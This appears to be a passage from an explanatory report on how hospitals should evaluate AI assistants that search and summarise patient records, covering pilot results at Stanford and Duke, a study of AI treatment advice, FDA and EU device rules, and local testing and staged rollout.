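Omissions were again the most common problem, but they seem much rarer than on BRIE, where the same model missed about a quarter of the reference facts. One reason may be that a single hospital stay is easier to summarise than years of notes. Physicians may also have ignored omissions that did not matter to them, or failed to notice some that did. The pilot cannot separate these explanations because nobody listed beforehand the facts each summary needed.

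The pilot also shows why a hospital should measure time savings instead of asking physicians to estimate them. Physicians thought they saved more than ten minutes per summary. Computer logs showed that five of seven physicians saved at most 2.9 minutes, and the difference was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues assumed ten minutes saved per question when they estimated that ChatEHR's chat tool saves $2.2 million a year.

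Some problems appear only when a hospital tests the complete system. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge summary task at Duke found that Scout sometimes misread how drug doses were described and calculated the wrong totals. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. Yeh and colleagues report that Duke then told Scout to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. In May, Duke found that part of the search could fail midway, which could have let Scout answer without evidence. A benchmark of the underlying model would probably have missed both problems.

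### Whether doctors make better plans with AI advice

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested an advice system based on Gemini 3 Flash with nine primary care physicians and 200 written cases, one physician per case. Each physician wrote a plan, read the system's advice, and could then revise the plan. The share of plans that followed BMJ Best Practice rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% on specialist cases. Ratings improved for 51 plans and worsened for 6. In eight cases, a physician added an inappropriate test or treatment after reading the advice.

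This before-and-after comparison had no group that revised its plans without AI advice, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. A model graded the plans, and its detailed criteria may favour long, thorough answers over the short lists of next steps that physicians tend to write. More than half of the cases were outside routine primary care, which probably lowered the physicians' initial scores.

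The physicians did not accept every suggestion. One of them, for example, rightly rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test.

The cases were short and already included the patient's history and test results, so the experiment did not test whether doctors notice when an assistant has overlooked something in a long record. Better treatment plans also do not necessarily make patients healthier. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in primary care in which an AI tool improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

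### What regulators require

In the United States, only some of the software that helps doctors make decisions is legally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it decides which software qualifies in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). To stay outside the device rules, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* adds that software for summarising patient data may fall outside the rules, while software intended for time-critical decisions remains a device.

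A record assistant may therefore be legal to use even though the FDA has never reviewed its accuracy. Links to source notes help a doctor review the basis for an answer, but they don't show what the answer leaves out. A hospital should also ask which uses the developer intends. An assistant intended for preparing clinic visits may be unsuitable, legally as well as medically, for an emergency doctor who needs to know within a minute whether a patient takes a blood thinner.

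Whether the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) applies to software also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. Medical device software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an independent body. A tool that only stores records or performs a simple search may fall outside the regulation, but one that interprets a patient's history to guide treatment is more likely to be covered. Hospitals that build devices for their own use are exempt from some requirements if they meet certain conditions. The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in devices that need an independent assessment. Lawmakers have been revising these rules, so a hospital should check the current versions.

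### What to test locally

The most useful test uses the hospital's own records and the tasks its doctors will give the assistant. In Stanford's early pilots of the technology behind ChatEHR, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were. Success with one task therefore did not carry over to another, even within the same organisation.

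To measure omissions, clinicians should list the facts an answer needs before they see the assistant's reply, and mark those that could change treatment. A few doctors should do the same tasks without the assistant, in the time they would normally have. The hospital can then judge whether the assistant misses more than its doctors do.

Cahoon and colleagues warn against treating a high overall score as evidence that a system can handle record retrieval in general. A hospital needs separate results for each type of question, including at least single facts, questions that span several visits, old evidence and questions whose answers are not in the record. It might then allow doctors to use the assistant to look up a biopsy result but not to rely on it for a complete list of past antibiotics. Until the assistant has done well on such lists, a doctor who gets the answer "no record of metronidazole"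 should search the record before prescribing.

Duke expands access to saved tasks in stages. A clinician can use a personal task if they check every output. Sharing it with up to about five people requires a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients. Sharing it with up to about 20 requires at least 30 evaluated runs. Wider use requires central approval and continuing checks. By August 2026, two of 752 saved tasks had received that approval.

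Limiting early access makes sense because small tests miss many problems. If each case is scored pass or fail, a task that fails one time in five has a 33% chance of passing all five cases. Even 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated Duke's thresholds.

The hospital should repeat its tests whenever the model changes. Stanford reruns the relevant test for its automated tasks each time a developer updates or withdraws a model. Comparing the old and new answers question by question helps, because a new model can have the same average score but fail on questions the old one got right. Adding questions from recent admissions, as BRIE does, keeps the test close to current practice.

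Changes to the surrounding software matter just as much. Under Scout's two-year limit, a doctor who did not think to search further back by entering the dates would miss the woman's 2022 antibiotics, even if the model had not changed.
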